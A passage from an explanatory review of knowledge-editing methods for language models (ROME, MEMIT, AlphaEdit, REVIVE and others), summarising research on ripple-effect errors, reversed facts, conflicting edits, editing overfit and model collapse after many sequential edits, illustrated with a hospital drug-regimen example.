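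Some of the remaining problems may come from a high learning rate. ROME and MEMIT normally use a rate of 0.5 when they search for the new vector. Ye and colleagues found that this pushes the vector far outside the model's usual range, even though a later step shortens it again. Lowering the rate to 0.01 made MEMIT's vectors look normal. With this change alone, MEMIT did better on every measure in their comparison than a more elaborate version designed to stop the new answer from appearing where it doesn't belong. Later methods, including AlphaEdit, kept the high learning rate, so some published failures may reflect that choice more than any basic limit of weight editing.

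## How can a successful edit create wrong facts elsewhere?

An edited model can give the new answer to the target question, however it is worded, and still be wrong about closely related facts. It may fail to update facts that should have changed with the edit, or change facts that should have stayed the same. Researchers have documented five kinds of error, mostly by testing deliberately false edits.

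| Error | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence doesn't follow | The British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak | The prime minister is still married to Carrie Johnson |
| The reversed fact stays old | Paris becomes the capital of England | The capital of England is still London |
| Two edits contradict each other | Marie's husband becomes Jacques, then Jacques's wife becomes Maurice | Jacques is still Marie's husband |
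| Other true answers fade | An editor replaces one of a person's several awards, then restores it | The person's other awards become less likely answers |
| The subject's other facts change | The basketball player James moves to the Warriors, then becomes an English citizen | James plays for Phoenix |

### Consequences that don't follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts that have to change with it (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*). If a knowledge graph represents what the model knows, the ripple effect is the set of triples to add, alter or delete so that the graph describes the world after the edit. Some edits have much larger ripple effects than others. Moving Rome to France requires changing the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome, while giving the musician Prince a new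 brother requires very few other changes.

An edit that gives Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, illustrates the six tests. After the edit, the model's answers should also identify Prince as Carminowe's sibling, include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). The answers should be the same when the question uses the name "Prince Roger Nelson". They should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling and correctly identify Prince's mother.

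The researchers scored only edits that had succeeded, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known. Even so, weight editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions. The edited models usually handled aliases correctly but often missed logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model drew the logical conclusion in 53.8% of tests on randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% of tests on popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts attached to them, so an edit requires more of those facts to change.

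When a model misses a consequence of an edit, its response is usually something other than the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model declined to answer in 45%, produced a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and gave the old answer in 20.5%. For a doctor, a non-answer is the least dangerous of these failures. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than editing. On the randomly chosen subjects, it raised LLaMA's average score from 48.7% to 82.5%, and most of the remaining failures were non-answers.

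*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains, with questions that depend on two to four facts, up to four of which have changed. After MEMIT edits, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts, and it could recall every link in 91.3% of the chains. But it correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions about whole chains. With ROME, it answered 7.4%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the scores to 11.8% for MEMIT and 19.9% for ROME.

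GPT-J had answered 40.5% of the chain questions when they depended on facts from its original training, so its limited reasoning ability doesn't explain the drop. Ye and colleagues' results for a recent chat model suggest that newer models lose less accuracy.

### Reversed facts

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, edited models to change facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", then asked for the capital of England. They kept only cases where the model had known the original reversed fact, in this example that London is the capital of England. Llama-3 8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 98.45% of the forward questions but only 0.88% of the reversed ones. Placing the new fact in the prompt with worked examples got 51.78% of the reversed questions right.

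In the key-value picture, the reversed score is so low because the edit changes what the layer returns for the key of "Paris", while the reversed question uses the key of "England". An editor that leaves the outputs for other keys unchanged therefore also leaves the outdated reversed fact in place. Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues tried did not even raise the probability of the desired reversed answer. The order in which a model reads and writes is only part of the problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that fill in masked words anywhere in a sentence and could therefore complete a fact from either end. Even in these models, an update fitted to one key may not affect the reversed question, so the proposed method writes keys for both ends.

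Treatment comparisons could go wrong in a different way, because a question comparing FULV and IFL names both regimens in either order. If an edit has tied "inferior" to the key of FULV, that key is also present when someone asks how IFL compares with FULV. The model might then answer "inferior" again, which is worse than keeping the old answer of "no difference".

### Edits that contradict each other

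Writing the reversed fact as a second edit closes this gap, but the two edits then have to agree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested edits that conflict in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. They first edited a model to make Jacques the husband of Marie, then edited it again to make Maurice the spouse of Jacques, which should cancel the first edit. They measured how much the second edit lowered the probability of the fact it contradicted.

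Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J reduced that probability by 97%, and MEND reduced it by 61%. ROME reduced it by 0.06%, and MEMIT raised it slightly. ROME can overwrite its own edits. When the second edit had the same subject and relation as the first, it cut the old fact's probability by 94%. But in the Marie and Jacques case, ROME stores one edit under Marie and the other under Jacques, so neither overwrites the other.

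Suppose a hospital edits a model to record that FULV is inferior to IFL, and a year later someone enters the correction with the names reversed, as "IFL compared with FULV: no difference". The model could then contain both claims. A program can catch such conflicts before the edit by checking each new triple against a knowledge graph and its rules, as *OneEdit* (2024) does.

### Other true answers to the same question

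Many relations have several true objects, such as the awards a person has won. To test whether editing one object harms the others, Li and colleagues replaced a true object with a false one and then changed it back, which should return the model to its original state.

When an edit inserted a false object unrelated in meaning to the true ones, the other true answers became less likely in 79% of cases with ROME on GPT-J, 72% with MEMIT and 97% with fine-tuning. These figures count any fall in probability, and some fall is unavoidable because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one and the edit raises one of them. A model could therefore score badly on this measure and still list all the true answers.

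The proposed remedy is to train on three true objects at once. This reduced the 72% for MEMIT to 4%, although part of the improvement presumably comes from the objects included in the edit. It also lowered the edit success rate from 99.7% to 80.3%. The practical lesson for a graph relation with many objects is to write the whole list, even if only one entry has changed.

### One subject, one key

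ROME and MEMIT calculate the key from the last token of the subject's name, so all the facts about a subject have nearly the same key. The formula for a single layer shows what follows. Suppose the first edit, with key $k$ and value $v_1$, moves James to the Warriors, and the second, with the same key and value $v_2$, makes James an English citizen. The overlap between the keys is 1, so after the second edit the layer returns

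$$(W+\Delta)\,k = Wk + (v_2 - Wk)\cdot 1 = v_2.$$

The second edit keeps only as much of $v_1$ as $v_2$ happens to contain. The search for $v_2$ starts from the layer's current output, which may preserve some of the first edit, but the loss has no term for James's team. Writing both facts in one batch doesn't solve the problem. When two keys are identical, the output with the least total squared error is the average, $(v_1+v_2)/2$, which contains only half of each vector.

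Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, showed that this happens in practice. CounterFact could hardly have revealed the problem because it averages only 1.1 records per subject, so they built S2RKE, which averages 4.9 records for each of 4,503 subjects. They then compared edits to a single subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET did clearly worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and another older method hardly changed, though they were less effective to begin with. When two MEMIT edits shared a subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

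An edit can also damage facts that nobody edited. Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL about other relations of the edited subject, using only questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Afterwards it answered 34% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the editing method. A curated medical graph may have dozens of triples for one drug, so updating one of them would put the model's knowledge of the others at risk.

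### Editing overfit

According to *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), when an edited model gets a question wrong, it often gives the new object from the edit instead of the right answer. The paper calls this editing overfit. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model may answer "Steve Jobs" when someone asks which college the founder of Microsoft attended.

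The table shows the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the new object on three kinds of question for which that object was always the wrong answer. LTI is the proposed remedy.

| Model | Other questions about the subject | The same question about other subjects | Questions that need a second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MEND | 12.1% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| MEMIT | 33.5% | 1.0% | 25.8% |
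| ROME | 54.2% | 2.5% | 41.0% |
| ROME with LTI | 10.2% | 0.7% | 11.1% |

ROME and MEMIT barely change what the model says about other companies' founders, but they associate Jobs with nearly everything about Microsoft, as we would expect from the shared key. CounterFact's locality questions are about other subjects, so an editing method can pass them and still create these false associations. Plain fine-tuning also spreads the new object to other subjects, with an average probability of 56%.

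Overfitting also changes how we should interpret the poor results on chains of facts. On two-step questions, ROME raised the average probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the model had learned to use the new fact to some extent, but the new object was usually even more probable.

Adding more text about the edit doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers added paraphrases of the new fact to MEMIT's training examples, the model did better on paraphrases and worse on everything else, because every paraphrase has the same answer. Adding other facts about the subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, did reduce overfitting. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples helped, but their examples included consequences and contrasts, which call for different answers.

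LTI (Learn the Inference) works like the distillation methods described earlier. The unedited model is given the new fact in its prompt, and the editor searches for a value that makes the edited model's internal vectors and output probabilities match those of the unedited model. With ROME, this cut the new object's probability on other questions about the subject by about four fifths, while success on rewordings fell only from 99.3% to 96.3%. Even so, the correct answer was more probable than the new object on only 28% of those other questions, compared with 80% before editing. Ye and colleagues found that part of the problem may be a learning rate that is too high.

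### Errors up to five links away

All these tests look for damage where there is a logical or verbal connection to the edit. But *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted changes mainly follow correlations between the model's internal vectors, which needn't match what people consider related. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, using FACTPROP, a graph they built with 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts across 39 types of relation. They generated the facts with a language model and used a program to check them against Wikidata. They left out relations with several equally good answers so that wrong answers would be easy to recognise.

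The researchers tested four models: two sizes of Qwen3.5 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Qwen3.6 (27 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). Each update replaced the object of a true fact with a plausible false one, for example making Lyon the capital of France. The training set had 150 questions and answers about the false fact, plus 500 others meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on two of the matrices in the attention layers. They then asked about facts one to five links away from the update, sampling up to 30 at each distance. They counted a flip when the model answered a question correctly before the update and exactly the same question wrongly afterwards.

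Flips occurred at every distance between the updated fact and the tested fact. Across about 139,000 pairs of these facts, the flip rate was 38% for the smallest model, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma. These overall rates don't rise with model size, although Zhang and colleagues describe larger models as less stable at long range.

The main finding is that facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare answers in all four models, whether the update itself concerned a popular or a rare answer. An answer's popularity is the number of facts in the graph that point to it, and "United States" is the most popular. Updates to facts with popular answers also tended to do more damage elsewhere, although this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. These results are surprising because earlier research had found rare facts more fragile. That research was about which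 facts are hard to learn and retain, whereas this study covers facts the model already answers correctly.

Popularity in the graph may be a proxy for other factors. Answers that many facts point to are often countries, so the relation could matter as much as the answer. The researchers accept that relation frequency may contribute and call for tests that control for it. A model may also get some questions right because "United States" is a good default guess. An update that changes the model's default guesses would make those answers wrong first.

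### What the FACTPROP checks rule out

Confusion between similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, seems to explain few of the flips. Zhang and colleagues compared the spelling of the entity in the update with that of the entity in the tested fact. Pairs with very similar names flipped more often, at 63.5%, but made up only 0.8% of all pairs. Pairs with clearly different names made up 90%, and about 35% of those flipped. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the average correlation between name similarity and flipping was practically zero.

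Similar spelling therefore can't explain most of the errors. Similar internal representations still could, because cities with very different names can have very similar vectors. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, similarity between vectors predicted the order of the damage.

The other check tested whether the update had harmed the whole model, in which case facts would flip everywhere, regardless of the links in the graph. The researchers asked each updated model 50 unrelated factual questions. They explain that a stable score would show that the model had not collapsed, but they don't report the score.

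Their other results suggest that broad damage is likely. In a later experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 93.9% one link from the update, 79.6% at two links and 74.6% at five. If errors spread along the links, we would expect a much steeper decline between two links and five. The researchers also trained models on batches of 100 false facts from CounterFact or MQuAKE, then tested them on facts that shared no entity with the batch. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, between 76% and 90% of correct answers flipped. A batch is a larger update than a single false fact, but these results show that an answer can flip even when its fact shares no entity with the update.

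FACTPROP gives good evidence that LoRA training on false facts can damage many other facts, and that facts with popular answers are more vulnerable. But it doesn't establish that errors spread from fact to fact. Training a model on only the 500 protective examples would show how much of the damage comes from the false fact. The choice of matrices may also matter, because changes to the attention layers affect how the model processes every question, whereas ROME's change acts mainly on inputs whose keys resemble the subject's.

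### PopAnchor

Zhang and colleagues used the popularity result to decide which old facts to protect. Their method, PopAnchor, adds the same kind of KL penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used in self-distillation, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the original model as the teacher. It applies the penalty only to anchors, a small set of old questions with popular answers. The table compares flip rates for different choices of 100 anchors. The first row covers single-fact updates, and the others cover batches of 100.

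| Updates and model | No anchors | Popular | Random | Rare | Similar to the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTPROP, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 72.1% | 76.4% | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| CounterFact, Gemma 4 31B | 76.5% | 55.7% | 68.5% | 65.9% | 77.7% |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| MQuAKE, Gemma 4 31B | 9.3% | 6.2% | 35.1% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

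Popular anchors did best in every row, which supports choosing them if there is room for only a few. Their advantage over random anchors is mostly between 4 and 13 points, and each of the last four rows comes from a single batch. Oddly, random anchors in the last row made forgetting almost four times as common as no anchors did, which suggests that the rates vary a good deal from run to run. PopAnchor reduces the damage but doesn't make this kind of training safe, because a model that still loses 68% of its correct answers near an update is unusable.

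Prioritizing popular facts could be wrong for medicine. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could leave rare facts with less protection, and a rare drug interaction may matter more to a patient than a fact that many other facts point to.

### What else should change?

We can call an edited model's answer an error only if we know what the model ought to believe after the edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that we often don't know this. Editing is a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should take in new information, and philosophers have not agreed on a general solution.

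One example is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. The edit doesn't specify which, so no test can mark one nationality for Obama as correct. Ordinary corrections can have the same problem. An edit stating that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't give the new address.

In one test, Li and colleagues relied on a convention to decide which conclusion should follow from two conflicting edits. They changed the language of *Hamlet* to French, and then the language Shakespeare wrote in to German. They expected the model to conclude that *Hamlet* is in German. With ROME, the second edit also cut the probability that Shakespeare's notable work is *Hamlet* by 81%, which they count as damage. But someone who had learned both new facts could reasonably conclude that Shakespeare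 didn't write *Hamlet*. The shared key for "Shakespeare" is a far more likely cause of the drop than any such reasoning, but the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Many consequences are also only probable. Hase and colleagues built a test in which the right probabilities are known exactly. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on sentences about an invented world based on Wikidata, where a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. A statistical model that counts the same sentences gives the ideal answer:

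$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

Suppose 60% of one university's graduates are politicians, compared with 5% at a film school. If an edit changes a person's alma mater from the film school to the university with 95% confidence, the probability that this person is a politician should rise from 5% to $0.95\times0.60+0.05\times0.05$, or about 57%.

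After LoRA edits, the model gave the new school every time. But when the edit should also have changed a dependent fact, such as the most likely occupation, the model gave the right answer in only 1% of cases. A model that updated no dependent facts would score about the same, so the edit didn't propagate. Larger models might do better. The edit also didn't raise the probability of the sentence saying that the new fact "is true", but the model hadn't properly learned such logical expressions before the edit.

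Who should work out the consequences of an edit is partly a matter of choice. We can expect a language model to infer them itself if it is like a person with beliefs, but if it is like a database, whoever maintains it has to enter each one separately. Hase and colleagues think current models have features of both.

They also point out that an edit usually arrives without a source. This matters for FULV, which the record lists as "inferior" although two randomised trials found no significant difference. A doctor who knew those trials would want to know the basis for the new verdict before changing any other belief. A large new trial might lead the doctor to reconsider other regimens that contain irinotecan as well, whereas a data-entry mistake should change nothing. The triple and the resulting edit are the same in both cases.

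## Why do models break down after many edits?

The errors described so far can follow from a single edit or a small batch. After many rounds of editing, a model can lose almost all of its abilities along with the facts.

### Gradual loss, then sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked this breakdown in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They edited facts from the CounterFact dataset one at a time, never using the same subject twice. As they went, they checked whether the model still knew its earlier edits and could still do four simple language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

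ROME damaged the model in two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model gradually forgot earlier edits and did worse on similar subjects and on the language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit broke it. From that point the model failed the tasks, had forgotten almost all its edits and could no longer take in new ones. MEMIT lasted longer, and on GPT-J the sudden breakdown began after about 1,400 edits.

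The edit that broke a ROME model was harmful by itself. It disabled even a previously unedited model, and such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. *The Fall of ROME* (2024) traced the problem to the code, though Gupta and colleagues had considered it a fundamental limitation of ROME. The code computed the subject's key both with and without random text in front of it, and mixed the two versions in the update formula. The denominator could then come close to zero, which made the update enormous.

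With MEMIT, however, the last edit before the collapse did not do the same harm to a fresh model, so the accumulated effects of earlier edits must have caused the collapse.

The number of editing rounds seems to matter more than the number of facts. GPT-J did not collapse in the original MEMIT test, which wrote 10,000 facts in a single batch. MEMIT balances all the new facts in a batch against one another, but in a sequence it calculates each edit without protecting the earlier ones. An operator could therefore keep the original weights and reapply the whole corrected list of facts whenever the graph changes. This would prevent damage from accumulating across rounds, though each update would take hours and the evidence comes from an old model and a lenient score.

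### Dominant directions in the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the part of a weight matrix that fails. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part takes the component of the incoming vector along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Both sets are called the matrix's singular directions, and the $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. A direction is dominant if its singular value is large, so the layer responds strongly to inputs along it. The original matrix in the two-dimensional example has one part with a singular value of 1, which maps $(1,0)$ to itself, and another with a singular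 value of 0.

The first of three experiments on the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B kept only the strongest directions, those with the largest singular values, which together made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model still achieved about 63% of its original score on a set of language tasks. The second experiment added random noise of equal size to different groups of directions. Noise in the strongest groups badly damaged the model's performance, while noise in the weakest had almost no effect.

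In the third, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Performance on both the edits and the language tasks held up until about round 10, then fell quickly, and was almost gone by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they started.

The timing doesn't match perfectly. One measure of the dominant part as a whole dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. We can't tell from this experiment alone whether the rotation causes the collapse or is another symptom of it.

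### REVIVE

A better test is to protect the dominant directions and see whether the model survives. Zhang and colleagues did this with REVIVE, a filter that works on the updates of any weight editor. It expresses an update $\Delta$ in terms of the singular directions and deletes every component that involves a dominant input or output direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k} \left(u_i^{\top}\Delta\, v_j\right) u_i v_j^{\top}.$$

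Here $k$ is the number of protected directions. In the main tests, these directions accounted for 10% of the sum of the singular values.

The two-dimensional example shows what the filter costs. The plain update for the new key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which destroyed the old fact, was

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -0.64 & -0.48 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

REVIVE keeps only the $0.6$ at the bottom right. The old key still returns $(1, 0)$, so the old fact is preserved. But the new key returns $(0.8, 0.36)$, so the answer is still A and the edit fails. When applied to AlphaEdit's update, the filter keeps $1.67$ in the same position. The new key then returns $(0.8, 1.0)$, which is just enough to change the answer to B. Protecting one direction out of two is much more restrictive than what REVIVE does to a real matrix, but the same trade-off appears there. When the researchers raised the protected share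 from 5% to 30% for MEMIT on Llama 3, success on reworded CounterFact edits fell from 86% to 68%, while the score on similar subjects rose from 60% to 72%.

The table compares REVIVE with other restraints on weight editing, using Llama 3 after 10,000 edits in rounds of 100. RECT applies only part of each update, choosing individual weights by how much they would change. PRUNE keeps the update's largest singular value from exceeding that of the original matrix. NSE changes only the neurons that respond most to the fact. The scores for new facts come from ZsRE, and those for similar subjects come from CounterFact, where guessing would give about 50%.

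| Method | New facts | New facts, with REVIVE | Similar subjects | Similar subjects, with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 35.7% | – | 89.7% | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 83.5% | 48.1% | 62.2% |
| RECT | 0.0% | 84.2% | 50.6% | 63.1% |
| PRUNE | 0.0% | 56.6% | 48.6% | 54.8% |
| NSE | 45.6% | 94.4% | 86.1% | 65.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 90.6% | 93.4% | 52.3% | 60.2% |

REVIVE prevents the collapse. Models edited with it kept 86% of their performance on language tasks on average, whereas models edited with MEMIT or RECT alone were close to zero after 3,000 edits, and those edited with AlphaEdit alone were after 8,000. REVIVE also helped MEND, a very different kind of editor. On GPT-J, MEND's score on ZsRE was 2.4% after 50 edits without REVIVE and 81.2% after 1,000 edits with it. The filter adds about 16 seconds to the 814 that MEMIT needs for 100 edits.

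Even with REVIVE, the score on similar subjects (last column) fell from about 90% to between 55% and 66%, so the edits still spread to facts that should have stayed the same. After 20,000 CounterFact edits, it was 57% for MEMIT and 58% for AlphaEdit, both with REVIVE. On ZsRE, after about 19,000 edits, these two combinations still gave 84% and 93% of the new answers, respectively. These scores all come from the standard tests, and Zhang and colleagues left stricter evaluation for later work.

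REVIVE's success is fairly strong evidence that the dominant directions matter, but the filter may also work partly because it keeps the weights small. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of one GPT-J matrix, a measure of its overall size, grew from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to only 163 with it. PRUNE's poor results suggest that limiting the weights' size is not enough. A more direct test would be to delete the same number of randomly chosen directions, but the researchers don't report doing this.

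### How far does AlphaEdit's protection reach?

AlphaEdit's original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then tested up to 10,000. The table shows how often each model gave the new CounterFact answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
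|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A broken model prefers each answer about half the time, so a score near 50% means the edits are lost. GPT-J's recovery from 48% to 98% is hard to believe, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real. Zhang and colleagues' results support the figures at 10,000 edits for two models. On reworded questions, the two studies found 61% and 57% for Llama 3 8B and 90% and 87% for GPT-J, but they disagree widely on GPT-2 XL, with 49% and 77%. The results at 5,000 edits are also odd, because all four models scored almost the same even though GPT-J's general abilities had not collapsed. A fault in those runs seems more likely than a collapse that later edits repaired.

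Llama 3 8B's general abilities also declined. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Changing only facts can also weaken a model's safety training. After about 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B did much worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

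Even at 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit did not work on every model. Qwen 2.5 3B preferred the new answer 99.8% of the time, but Phi-3 and Gemma 2 scored only 49% and 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the design of Phi-3 and Gemma 2 is the cause. Phi-3 merges weight matrices that most models keep separate, which may lead the method to look for the subject in the wrong place. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, so a change to the weights doesn't reach the rest of the model the way the formula assumes. The Phi-3 result may also reflect a problem with the test, since the unedited model hardly distinguished the old answers from the new ones.

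### Weak directions in the activations

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the fragility somewhere else. They study a layer's activations, the vectors it produces as the model reads text. Along some directions these vectors vary a lot from one text to the next, and along others they hardly vary at all. Let $c_k$ be the change that an edit causes along direction $k$, let $n$ be the number of sampled texts, and let $\sigma_k$ now be the singular value of the matrix of activations, so that $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is their typical size along that direction. The relative change is

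$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose an edit shifts the activations by 0.1 along two directions. If their usual size is 10 along the first and 0.01 along the second, the shift is only 1% of the usual size along the first but ten times what later layers normally receive along the second. Such differences are extreme in real models. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest. If successive edits push in the same direction, the relative change also grows in proportion to the number of edits.

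The formula is correct, but it doesn't establish that changes in weak directions do any harm. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and offer correlations as evidence. Over a sequence of MEMIT edits, for example, reliability was lower when relative change was higher (a rank correlation of −0.96). But both would change as edits accumulate, whether or not one causes the other. The correlation was weak for AlphaEdit.

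There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. After a single edit, $R_k$ was above 1 along more than 99.9% of directions in most of the layers measured, yet a model with one edit still works. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME also appeared to change the activations by exactly the same average amount in several layers of Llama 3.1, for example 9.00 in layer 30. Three different updates are unlikely to do this, so part of the measured change may not come from the edits.

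### Can both theories hold?

The two theories are compatible in principle because they concern different matrices, so a model could be fragile in both ways. Zhang and colleagues use "dominant direction" to mean one that the weights amplify, while Ren and colleagues use "weak direction" to mean one along which the activations rarely vary.

As explanations of the collapse, however, they lead to different expectations about REVIVE, which removes the strongest directions from every update and leaves only directions where the layer's response is weaker. Activations along those output directions will often be small too, so by Ren's formula the relative change there should be large. Yet models edited with REVIVE don't collapse after 10,000 edits. This result favours the explanation based on dominant directions, but not decisively, because REVIVE leaves many directions of middling strength open and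 directions that are weak in the weights need not be weak in the activations.

Ren's own data also support this. Ren compared the ten strongest activation directions of Llama 3.1 before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. With ROME, the similarity was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after twenty and 0.03 after fifty. Reliability fell over the same edits from 73% to 43% to 2%. With AlphaEdit, the similarity was still 0.96 at the end of the full sequence, and the model still gave most of the new answers. The strongest directions therefore changed sharply when the model broke down. The similarity scores for larger groups of directions, which include weaker ones, jump between nearly 0 and 0.94 from one edit to the next, so they are hard to interpret.

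Weak directions may matter more when an edited model keeps its general abilities but gives worse answers about subjects similar to the edited ones. ROME and AlphaEdit are designed to write into directions that common facts hardly use, and a rare fact may depend on those directions. Nobody has tested this possible explanation.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from the facts instead of the directions. Superposition is the term for the unavoidable overlap of keys in a crowded layer. The paper extends ROME's formula from one edit to a sequence and finds that each edit disturbs an old fact in proportion to

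$$\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*},$$

where $k^*$ is the new key, $k$ the old one and $C$ the covariance of the keys. This is the same fraction that determined how much of ROME's correction reached the old key in the two-dimensional example. If it were zero for every pair of facts, editing could continue without loss, but the researchers found overlap in all the language models they examined.

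Small overlaps add up much faster when they all push an output in the same direction. If each of 2,000 edits moves an old output by 0.01 in a random direction, the total shift is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{2000}$, or 0.45. If they all push the same way, it is 20. The random case fits the slow early phase of forgetting but doesn't explain the sudden phase. Feedback might explain that phase. MEMIT calculates each correction from the current state of the model, so a damaged model may need larger corrections, which damage it further. The jump in the weights that Gupta and colleagues observed is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

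### What survives in ordinary use

Most of the scores above come from lenient or standard tests. Ren and colleagues instead let edited models write freely and had a language model judge whether each answer matched the expected one. Its judgments matched human judgments in 96% of the 250 cases checked. The table shows the reliability of Llama 3.1 8B as Ren and colleagues edited ZsRE facts in sequence.

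| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 69% |

A hospital that changed twenty facts a week would reach 1,000 edits in about a year. With MEMIT, it would see no sign of the collapse in the first 500 edits. Only AlphaEdit remains usable, and its performance depends on its settings. In a separate test, changing one setting raised its final reliability on the same model from 37% to 67%. Llama 2 and Mistral gave almost no correct answers after long sequences of AlphaEdit edits with either value of that setting.

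Ren and colleagues also tested SCR, a retrieval method that adds relevant stored facts to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Their second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model and method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
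| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |
| Reasoning model, unedited | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| Reasoning model, AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning model, SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

AlphaEdit's low locality score partly reflects the low accuracy of the unedited model. The judge compared answers with the correct ones, and the unedited reasoning model got only 15.5% of the unrelated questions right. AlphaEdit's 8.0% therefore means that the model lost about half of the few correct answers it had, and SCR's 15.5% means no net loss. A separate check used a stricter standard and counted how many unrelated answers stayed the same word for word. After sequential editing, the figure was 1.3% with AlphaEdit and 46% with SCR.

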